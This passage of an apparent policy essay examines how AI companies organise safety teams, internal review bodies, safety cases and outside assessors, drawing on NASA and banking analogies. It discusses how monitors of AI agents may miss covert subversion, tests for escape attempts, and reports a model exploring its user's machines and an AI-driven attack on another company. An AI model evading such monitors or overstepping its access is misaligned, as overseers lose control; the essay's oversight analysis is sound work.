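| AGI Readiness, 2024 | Ronnie Chatterji, for part of the work | Not public | Little needed | Not the team's task |
| Mission Alignment, 2026 | Not public | Seven before; not public after | Not public | Not public |
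| OpenAI's merged safety teams, including Preparedness, 2026 | Mia Glaese and Saachi Jain | Not public | An estimate for monitoring only | Delayed training runs and faster alignment training, after the attack |
| Anthropic's alignment research | A named research area | Not public | Not public | Flawed tasks taken out of future training |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Anca Dragan | Not public | Not public | Safety training of Gemini |
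| Meta's Responsible AI team, 2023 | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |

The end of Superalignment looks more like dissolution than integration. Its new lead soon left, the number of people working on AGI safety apparently fell by almost half, and OpenAI has not shown that the dispersed researchers went on to change its models. Safety research did still reach OpenAI's products. The company later trained its reasoning models to consult written safety rules before they answer, using a method it calls deliberative alignment. But that method deals with how current models respond to harmful requests, while the Superalignment team had worked on how to control much more capable models.

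The merger of July 2026 looks more like integration. Two named people are responsible, and OpenAI then made substantial changes. It says it delayed its largest reinforcement learning runs, sped up alignment training, locked away the model behind most of a public attack on another company, and set stricter alignment requirements for every stage of a model's life. It also says it put significantly more compute into monitoring models' written reasoning. But these changes followed the attack, which gave executives strong reasons to act however they had organised their safety staff. OpenAI also hasn't published how many of the changes came from its safety researchers and how many from its security department.

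AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment are poor tests of embedding because much of their work may have had little to do with training models. Meta's change is the oldest in the table, so it should be clear by now what became of the staff, but too little information is public to judge the result.

OpenAI could easily publish the missing figures. It could report how many people spent most of their time on safety in July 2026 and in July 2027, and what share of research compute they used, without revealing anything about a model's design. For each major model, it could also list a few training decisions that changed because a safety researcher objected, with the dates. An objection that changed a design months before any incident would be much better evidence of integration than a training run that the company paused after an attack.

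## Internal review bodies and the case for independence

An embedded safety researcher may see that a training run should stop but be unable to stop it, because her budget and career depend on the project. Companies in many industries deal with this by giving all or part of the decision to someone outside the project.

### Safety staff at NASA

NASA's loss of the space shuttle Columbia shows what can happen when reviewers depend on the project they review. The shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing all seven people on board. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in its report that August that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

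NASA had plenty of safety staff, but they depended on the shuttle programme for money. The safety office at headquarters wrote policy but had no direct authority over the people who did the daily work. The safety staff also had little capacity to do their own analysis. According to the board, they could therefore either approve the engineers' work more or less as it came, or argue in a meeting against people who nearly always had more information.

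After Columbia's launch, a group of engineers wanted pictures of the wing in orbit. Managers dropped the request, partly because nobody could point to a formal requirement for the pictures. Safety representatives attended the meetings about the foam strike but said little. Managers were used to foam coming off, since it had happened on 65 of the 79 flights for which NASA had usable pictures. The engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, although NASA normally required proof that it was safe.

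The board recommended a technical authority outside the shuttle managers' control. It would set the technical standards, and nobody else could grant exceptions to them. It would decide which events counted as abnormal and check for itself that a shuttle was ready to fly. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own budget and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff.

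The power to decide what counts as abnormal would have mattered a great deal in this case, because the programme's view of foam strikes changed over time. The shuttle's original requirements did not allow them, but after enough shuttles returned safely, the programme began treating them as a maintenance problem.

NASA adopted a version of these reforms. In June 2006, its chief safety officer and chief engineer both recommended against the next launch because foam could still come off the tank. Michael Griffin, the head of the agency, overruled them, and the shuttle returned safely. Unlike the engineers' request in 2003, their objections reached Griffin, but neither official could veto the launch.

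### Structural secrecy

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan's study of the 1986 shuttle disaster, uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's ordinary structure keeps people from knowing or understanding what their colleagues know, even when nobody is hiding anything. Engineers specialise, so each group understands mainly its own part. Reports get shorter as they go up the hierarchy, and a doubt that took an engineer ten pages to explain may reach the top as one line on a chart. Safety staff outside the project rely on the engineers they oversee to tell them what is worth checking.

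The evening before Challenger's launch, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets argued on a conference call against launching in the cold. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the call.

Structural secrecy can persist even if a company opens every restricted folder. At OpenAI, some staff had seen the agents' message board weeks before the Hugging Face attack, but the people leading the response in early July did not know the board existed. Independence can make structural secrecy worse, because a reviewer who works apart from the project depends more on its written summaries. She can partly guard against this by reading a random sample of raw transcripts before the summary.

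### Where the comparison fails

The shuttle had written technical requirements, so an independent authority could refuse exceptions to them. AI companies have few standards of this kind. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary rulebook for catastrophic risks, Anthropic concedes that it can't yet be highly specific in advance about which tests will show that a model has crossed a danger threshold. Its reviewers therefore have to judge whether an argument is strong enough, and that judgment is more open to pressure than a measurement is.

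NASA's headquarters also oversaw the shuttle programme and had other missions to run. An AI company's business is its models, and the chief executive, who is supposed to protect the safety reviewers, has the strongest reason to launch them. The closest equivalent to NASA headquarters is the board of directors, and most of its members have other jobs.

Competition is another difference. In its policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It gives this as its reason for no longer promising to keep risks acceptably low whatever its competitors do. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy included a promise to pause if the company couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. An independent reviewer could have enforced that promise fairly simply, but under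 the present policy she would also have to judge how far ahead of its competitors Anthropic is.

The NASA evidence is also limited, since it comes from two accidents at one agency. It shows how dependence can keep safety staff quiet, but not how often independent staff would have prevented an accident.

### The three lines of defence

Banks and many other large companies divide responsibility for risk into "three lines of defence". The first line is the staff whose work creates the risks, and they manage those risks day to day. The second line is a separate group that sets rules for these staff, advises them and challenges their decisions. The third line is the internal auditors, who check whether both groups are doing their jobs and report to the board of directors instead of to management.

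Jonas Schuett applied the model to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). He argued that it could reveal risks nobody was covering and help the board oversee management. The table shows where some current teams fit in the model. The placements are approximate because companies don't label their teams this way.

| Line | What it does | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| First: the builders | Reduce risks in their own work | Teams that train and release models, including any embedded safety researchers; teams that run filters |
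| Second: oversight | Set thresholds, test models and challenge the builders | OpenAI's Preparedness specialists and Safety Advisory Group; Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer; Google DeepMind's review councils |
| Third: internal audit | Check for the board that the other two groups do their work | No clear example; OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's yearly procedural review each do part of it |

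The boundary between building and oversight is weakest at OpenAI. In December 2025, the company advertised for a head of preparedness to lead the technical strategy and execution of its rules on severe risks, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). This is a typical oversight job, but since the disputed reorganisation of summer 2026, the specialists who do this work have ultimately reported to a vice-president responsible for both research and safety.

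The model has a mixed record in banking. In 2013, a British parliamentary commission on banking standards wrote that the model had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security" in many banks. The commission found that responsibilities were blurred and that risk and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people making the money. An AI company could repeat these faults if it gave its reviewers titles but no influence.

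Isabella Arndorfer and Andrea Minto, whose work Schuett cites, proposed a "fourth line" for banks, made up of government supervisors and external auditors. Outside assessors would play a similar role at AI companies. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that they have begun work at Anthropic.

### Who can say no at each company

OpenAI set up its Safety Advisory Group in December 2023, in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. The current rules are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company still called the foundation of its approach in May 2026. Anthropic's policy is version 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026. For Google DeepMind, the table uses a passage from the company's framework quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*.

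| Body | Who sits on it | What it sees | Whom it advises | Can it stop a training run or release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Safety leaders from several teams | Reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards | OpenAI's leaders | No, but it can recommend more tests or stronger protections |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Board members of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI | Briefings from company leaders, and further information on request | The full board | It can halt a release; its power over training is less clear |
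| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | One senior member of staff | Unredacted risk reports, internal criticism and reports of rule-breaking | The officer decides jointly with the chief executive | Yes, by refusing approval, though the policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the two |
| Google DeepMind's councils | Senior staff | Response plans for models that reach an alert threshold | They approve the plans themselves | They can reject a plan; the quoted passage doesn't mention stopping a run |

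OpenAI's advisory group is the clearest example of a review body without final authority. It can tell executives that a model's protections are too weak, but under *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders make the final decision. The group's members are also employees, so their jobs depend on the people they advise.

A model at the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before release, so a training run can finish before the framework requires them. At the more dangerous "Critical" level, a model also needs safeguards during development, so the group's advice should then affect training.

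OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more power and is further from the work. OpenAI created it in May 2024 with Sam Altman as a member. He left that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer science professor, became its chair. In October 2025, OpenAI confirmed to the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could halt a release. Kolter told the Associated Press soon afterwards that it could ask for delays, but he wouldn't say whether it ever had, because its proceedings are confidential.

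A committee like this also relies on executives for much of its information. *The Optimist* (2025), journalist Keach Hagey's book about Altman and OpenAI, describes a 2022 board meeting at which Altman said a joint safety board with Microsoft had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for the documents and found that the safety board had approved only one. If this account is right, the safety board had done its job, but the directors would not have learned its decision without asking for the documents.

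Anthropic's officer comes closest to having real sign-off authority. The officer approves relevant decisions about developing and deploying models and oversees whether the work required by the policy gets enough resources. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, took on the role in 2024, according to AI Productivity. In February 2026, thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* still listed the chief science officer among those who could veto major advances. Colleagues can hardly ignore someone that senior, but a chief science officer has a large stake in the research he may have to stop. The Columbia board wanted to separate responsibility for the work from the authority to stop it.

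The policy provides some checks on the officer. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the risk competitors already pose, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the risk report. Staff can report violations anonymously and can go to an executive who does not report to the officer. When a complaint is about the officer, at least one board member receives it.

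At least 200 Anthropic employees get the full risk report and can object if the public version hides too much. Until July, all staff with regular clearance received it. The company narrowed the group because some information that matters for judging risk seemed too sensitive to share so widely as the company grew. Whether this isolates the safety team depends on who still gets the report, and the policy doesn't require the group to include any particular researchers.

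These reports come out every three to six months, so a model may already be in internal use when the report covering it appears. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of recognising that such a model is significantly riskier than those it has already analysed. In its next full report, the company must then consider whether the decision to use the model still looks reasonable. Outsiders can judge that use only after it has begun, though the officer may have approved it beforehand.

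Google DeepMind's framework names three bodies that may approve a response plan: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The list uses "and/or", so an outsider can't tell which of them must approve a particular plan. The company has said that Shane Legg, a co-founder, leads the AGI Safety Council and that its chief operating officer co-chairs the Responsibility and Safety Council. Both have the authority to make colleagues listen, but like Kaplan, they also help run the company whose models they review.

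All these internal rules depend partly on the company's willingness to keep them. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary in *Voluntary commitments* and uses a separate framework to comply with the law. In an exchange reprinted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the critic Nathan Calvin objects that the separate framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. OpenAI's equivalent covers some internally used models, for risks that involve getting around human oversight.

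### The decision on Claude Opus 4

Public records rarely show an internal reviewer changing a release. For instance, Anthropic's Dario Amodei lists the delay of Mythos among the company's costly choices but does not credit a review body with the decision. The release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is better documented because Anthropic described the review in the model's system card.

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tested what the model could do and wrote a report, which the Alignment Stress Testing team criticised. The results were hard to interpret, so the teams spent several more rounds than usual questioning each other's assumptions. Their findings then went to the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive. The company could not rule out that the model would give meaningful help to someone with basic technical training who wanted to make a biological or chemical weapon. It released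 the model with stricter protections, including filters that block dangerous answers about biology.

This is good evidence that an internal review can affect a release. The critics were separate from the testers, the decision-makers saw both sides, and they chose the more cautious option without proof that the model was dangerous. It is weaker evidence of independence, because everyone involved worked for Anthropic and the stricter protections did not stop the launch. A reviewer would have found it much harder to get the model cancelled.

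Later events show why companies also need auditors. An internal setting switched off the new biology filters on the platforms where contractors rate the model's answers. The gap began in May 2025, when Anthropic first released a model with these filters, and lasted 11 months, according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*. The same setting stopped the system from recording alerts. About 50,000 contractors had nearly 133 million exchanges with the models in that time. Many of the outside firms that recruited them did not screen well enough to stop even an unsophisticated bad actor.

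Anthropic later ran all the exchanges through another model, which flagged 1,197. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest were deliberate attempts to test the system. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly worrying misuse. The company then raised its estimate of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low but not negligible". Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, treats this as a downgrade of the company's February verdict.

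The decision to order the filters was sensible, but for 11 months nobody noticed that they didn't cover every route to the model. An internal auditor could have listed the routes and sent a harmless test request through each one. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures, but the review does not assess the results. Anthropic also examined its own first year under the policy and found lapses, including a set of tests completed three days late, which is much easier to notice than a missing filter with its alarm switched off.

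Anthropic also had a model review its August 2026 risk report, as it later did with the Mythos 5.1 card. A copy of Claude Mythos 5 took 24 minutes to check the section on misaligned behaviour. It called the section honest overall but objected that one passage was more reassuring than the facts supported. A model can read far more than a human auditor and has no promotion at stake. But Mythos 5 was one of the models the report assessed, so a hidden fault in it could also make its review unreliable.

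A later decision shows how much depends on the reviewer's judgement. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI doubling the pace of AI progress. In early November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but found it plausible that those models had crossed this threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Its report on its newest model, Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, had concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the report and the filing can both be true, since the report is about a single model and the filing is about where the research is going.

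The decision mattered because once a risk report covers a model past this threshold, Anthropic must get a full outside review if the public version leaves out important information. A company that decides for itself when its models have passed a threshold therefore also decides when some of its stricter obligations begin.

### Safety cases before training

A safety case argues, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to decisions about developing a model, including training it, as well as deploying it.

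In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that safety cases should precede frontier training runs. This would reverse the burden of proof that the Columbia engineers faced, because the people who wanted to start a run would have to show that it was safe enough.

A case written this early can't include tests of the finished model, so it has to rely on smaller models, records of earlier runs and the planned safeguards. For example, a team might claim that its agents will not break out of their computing environment during training. To support the claim, it could audit the training tasks for rewards that encourage rule-breaking. If the audit found as many flawed tasks as Anthropic's did for Mythos 5.1, a reviewer could ask for repairs before the run started. The team could also plant escape attempts and report how many its monitors caught.

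The safety case would need updating during the run because behaviour can change, as it did in the run that OpenAI examined after the Hugging Face attack. It could require staff to count serious incidents separately from minor ones at each checkpoint and to pause the run if the serious ones exceed an agreed number.

Google DeepMind has used a related approach since at least September 2025, when it said that it reviews safety cases before publicly launching models that reach certain thresholds. It was also extending these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. OpenAI's proposal would apply earlier, when a design is easier to change but the evidence is weaker.

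Safety cases can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He found that the people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and that the independent adviser had failed to check the work properly. AI companies could easily make the same assumption about their models after several uneventful training runs.

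The value of OpenAI's proposal therefore depends on who reviews the case and whether they can reject it. If the case went to the current Safety Advisory Group, executives could still start the run against the group's advice. The reviewers would also need to know how to judge such cases, and on October 1 OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its work on them.

A stronger arrangement would combine embedding with independent review. Researchers inside the training team would help write the safety case, because they know which tasks and measurements matter. A small review staff, whose budget and careers the board controls, would then repeat some of the tests on its own compute and read a sample of the logs. A frontier run could not start without the review staff's approval, but they would have to decide within a fixed period, such as five working days, so that projects don't stall waiting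 for an answer.

Executives could reasonably object that these reviewers would refuse too often, since they would share the blame for an accident but get little credit for a successful model. The board could deal with this by hearing appeals and overruling the reviewers in writing when it disagreed. Directors could later compare the reviewers' warnings, including those they had overruled, with what happened during the run.

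## Outside assessors working inside the company

Even if the board controls a reviewer's budget, she still works for the company she reviews. Outside assessors, which are independent organisations that examine a company's models or safeguards, avoid that problem but usually see much less than an internal reviewer does.

METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 is a typical example. METR (2026) reached the model through an API, which lets a program send questions to a model and collect its answers. OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint and a second version that METR calls "railfree", along with answers to a questionnaire and the model's raw written reasoning. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post.

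Suppose a model behaves well on 1,000 test tasks. An assessor who can reach it only through an API can't tell whether the company trained it on very similar tasks, which would make the result less impressive. An assessor with a badge, a company laptop and access to internal tools can search the training data for similar tasks. She can also ask an engineer which tests the team dropped, and follow up the next day with a better question. She may also hear about a problem she hadn't thought to test for.

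A pilot at OpenAI that summer fell somewhere in between. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research each had one researcher there to test the system that monitors the company's own AI agents, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The two could read internal code and documentation and question some technical staff, but they were escorted on site and used OpenAI devices that "never left the premises".

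### From the September pledges to the agreements

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which AI companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

The details took longer to settle. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared exposing trade secrets. On October 14, METR proposed that developers let outside reviewers interview staff privately, publish their findings promptly, and disclose any redactions and limits on access.

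Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day, writing that evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. According to Infobae, they also need enough access to learn how the company trained its models and how its safeguards work, and the freedom to publish what they find.

Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, and only METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier will get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they are allowed to criticise in public.

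OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16. Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers' intentions. METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI models, will check the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies models' inner workings, will help monitor and debug training runs.

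### The terms compared

The table relies on Reuters for Anthropic's terms. For OpenAI's, it relies mainly on the texts that thezvi quotes from OpenAI and Apollo.

| Agreement | Length and team | What the assessor can use | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Length not reported; six people | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's risk assessment teams use them | METR's findings, with redactions but no veto |
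| OpenAI and Apollo | Four months; six people | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, approved staff, compute | Two reports, with redactions |
| OpenAI and METR | Not reported | Checkpoints, training and test attempts, and monitoring records from one training run | Findings, with redactions |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks; team size not reported | Selected models, alignment tests and results, safety case documents, approved staff, compute | Findings, but none about models OpenAI uses only internally |
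| OpenAI and Goodfire | Not reported | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Some findings; most of the work is for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's agreement involves much more work than the summer pilot. Six people working full-time for four months put in about 100 weeks of work, compared with six weeks for the two researchers in the pilot.

Access to code is less certain. OpenAI's general list of what assessors may receive includes source code, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, but the company says access depends on what each evaluation needs. The specific lists for Apollo, METR and Transluce don't mention code. METR had written in October that outside researchers would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, in a proposal quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment"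 doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

Both companies' terms can keep model architecture from the assessors, Anthropic's by name and OpenAI's through its broader exceptions for security and intellectual property.

The assessors also differ in how freely they can choose what to examine. Anthropic's staff can discuss most subjects with METR. At OpenAI, METR sets its own priorities, but only within the one training run, and Apollo has four specific claims to assess.

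### Apollo's four claims

Apollo's first report will cover training incentives, and its second will cover the other three claims. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. How much information readers lose through these removals depends on the claim.

To check the claim "Training did not incentivize subversion," Apollo needs the training tasks, the grading rules and a sample of attempts. The claim gains support if attempts in which the model secretly broke a restriction earned no more reward than honest ones. Records of staff intervening in training would show whether OpenAI found bad incentives and removed them. Apollo should draw the sample itself, since OpenAI promises "relevant" training data without saying who decides what is relevant. If OpenAI redacted the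 number of flawed tasks, readers might learn that bad incentives were rare but not whether that meant one task in 10,000 or one in 50.

**"Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion."** In red teaming, testers try to provoke bad behaviour. A clean result means little if the tests are weak, so Apollo could run the same tests on a model that researchers have trained to misbehave, to check that they detect the misbehaviour.

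The number of trials matters too. If a model never misbehaves in *n* independent trials, we can be about 95% confident that its true rate of misbehaviour under those conditions is below 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean trials, the rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 incidents a day at a company that gives its models a million tasks daily. OpenAI could reasonably keep the test scenarios secret, because a later model might learn to recognise them. But if it also redacted the number of trials, readers couldn't do this calculation.

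Evidence for the claim "Models have not attempted subversion during internal use" has to come from records of what models did while working for OpenAI's staff. OpenAI's list for the first stage of the assessment includes "monitoring systems and flagged behaviors" but doesn't mention sessions that the monitors passed as harmless. Apollo would need a random sample of those sessions to estimate what the monitors miss.

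If the monitors covered 80% of internal use and flagged half of the attempts they saw, each attempt would have a 40% chance of being noticed. The monitors would miss both of two attempts 36% of the time, and all of five attempts about 8% of the time. A report of no known attempts therefore means little if OpenAI redacts the monitors' coverage and accuracy.

The definition of subversion matters as well. OpenAI has already described a model that explored machines belonging to the employee it was working for. This is overstepping, but perhaps not covertly working against the developers. If OpenAI redacted borderline cases like this, readers wouldn't know what Apollo had counted as subversion.

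Apollo could test the claim that "reasoning behind subversion would be detectable" by giving the monitors the written reasoning from known cases of misbehaviour and counting how many they recognise. Repeating this at several checkpoints would show whether detection gets worse as training continues. OpenAI has a good reason to hide which cases its monitors miss, but it could publish the overall detection rate. If a model's architecture makes its reasoning harder to read, a redaction might also hide that cause.

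The claim about internal use depends on this one, because the absence of recorded incidents is reassuring only if the monitors would have detected an incident. Heavy redaction here would therefore weaken both findings.

### OpenAI's terms and Altman's pledge

Altman had promised outside assessors "employee-like access". The most obvious omission is Slack, which OpenAI's employees use for almost all their communication. Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale told NPR that none of the four assessors can read these messages. Without Slack, an assessor won't learn of a researcher's worried message about a training run unless somebody tells her.

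Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, argues that embedded auditing works only if auditors have an employee's access and aren't just hired for a specific job. He called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise". thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main function.

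Mother Jones objects that OpenAI can often approve the members of an assessor's team and the staff they interview. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, as the article discloses, but the objection is fair. A company can use its approval to screen out spies or to avoid a difficult critic, and outsiders can't easily tell which it has done.

OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase and expects to deepen them. Lama Ahmad, who leads assurance for its most advanced models, said assessors were getting "deep access" to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI also presents the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord. The accord requires independent assessments of safety controls, which is much less than Altman promised.

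OpenAI and Transluce plan another assessment, lasting about eight weeks, in early 2027. It would cover more models and how test results affect release decisions. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a broader assessment of its monitors by METR, but they haven't settled its scope. As OpenAI describes them, neither plan gives assessors access to Slack or lets them freely choose whom to interview. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that METR's current assessment is "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed.

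OpenAI has therefore not given outsiders the access that Altman pledged, though it may still do so. A small team is, however, more likely to finish a narrow assessment. Anthropic compares its own arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs made the opposite complaint about it, saying that six people can't audit a leading AI lab and would spend most of their time keeping up with documents, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Krell works for a security vendor, but METR and Redwood had the same trouble with the Hugging Face logs.

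### Results published by December 2026

METR published four relevant reports in October and November. The first, dated October 20 in METR's *Updates*, reviews what Anthropic wrote about misalignment in its August risk report.

Two days later, METR and Redwood published a summary of the summer pilot at OpenAI. They had found several new weaknesses in the company's monitoring system. OpenAI said it had fixed all those affecting the safeguards in use, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes. The summary was only a broad account, while OpenAI received a 61-page report. OpenAI could redact the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose any redactions. They told readers about this condition and said they expected more openness in future.

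The other two reports appeared on November 5. One was *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the nonprofit METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR writes that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

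Unlike readers of the OpenAI summary, readers of the Anthropic study therefore know roughly what is missing, but they still have to trust METR's judgement. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it. Outside experts who might have interpreted it differently cannot see it.

Anthropic also had wider redaction rights in this study than its October announcement suggests. The announcement, as Infobae quotes it, limits redactions to narrow categories defined in advance, but METR writes that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the post. The study may have had its own terms, or the companies may have agreed on them before the announcement.

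The other November 5 report is METR's review of the claims about automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. METR suggested that the company's models might already have crossed a warning threshold. It worked from a private version of the risk report and other unpublished data, and was still free to publish its disagreement on an important question.

OpenAI's November agreements appear to have produced no public reports by early December.

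### Do assessors make safety teams less isolated?

Assessors can help an isolated safety team by carrying findings from the engineers who train models to the researchers who study them, and by publishing concerns that executives have ignored. Goodfire will analyse models mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who can use its findings to make improvements. thezvi compares this to contract work. This arrangement makes Goodfire less convincing as an independent judge but perhaps more useful to a short-staffed team.

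An assessor's objection can also change a company's documents. In May, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of a section of Anthropic's February risk report, and expected the company to revise the public report along the lines it described. An Anthropic researcher with similar doubts would have had outside support.

Outside assessors can become isolated in the same way as the safety team. METR has roughly the same access at Anthropic as the company's own risk assessment teams, so if a manager keeps a project secret from those teams, METR may not learn of it either. It could still hear about the project from an engineer, since most of Anthropic's staff are allowed to talk to it. Apollo is less likely to hear about a secret project at OpenAI this way, because it can talk freely only to staff on OpenAI's approved list.

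Assessors also rely on employees to find the right documents, explain odd results and argue for more access. Korbak did this during the Hugging Face investigation, and OpenAI dismissed him about five weeks after the investigators published their findings. Whatever the reason for the dismissal, METR lost the contact who had pushed for it to get more access. A safety team with little influence in its own company probably can't get much access for outside assessors.

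The companies also choose their assessors and can decline to invite them back. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR takes no payment for this work, though AI companies have given it access to models and free use of them. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good relationships with companies affected its decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Goodfire's position is more delicate, since OpenAI considered buying it for over $5 billion, according to a report by The Information that thezvi cites. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down.

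METR also limits what its own staff can share with each other. It sorts sensitive information into six levels of confidentiality and restricts the most sensitive to a small group. An assessor puzzled by something she saw at an AI company may therefore be unable to ask the METR colleague who knows most about it.

A company could at least give its own safety researchers the assessors' full report instead of the redacted one, since they are already bound by confidentiality. CNA doesn't report who at OpenAI could read the 61 pages from the summer pilot. If only a few executives and security engineers could, the company's alignment researchers got only the same broad summary as everyone else.
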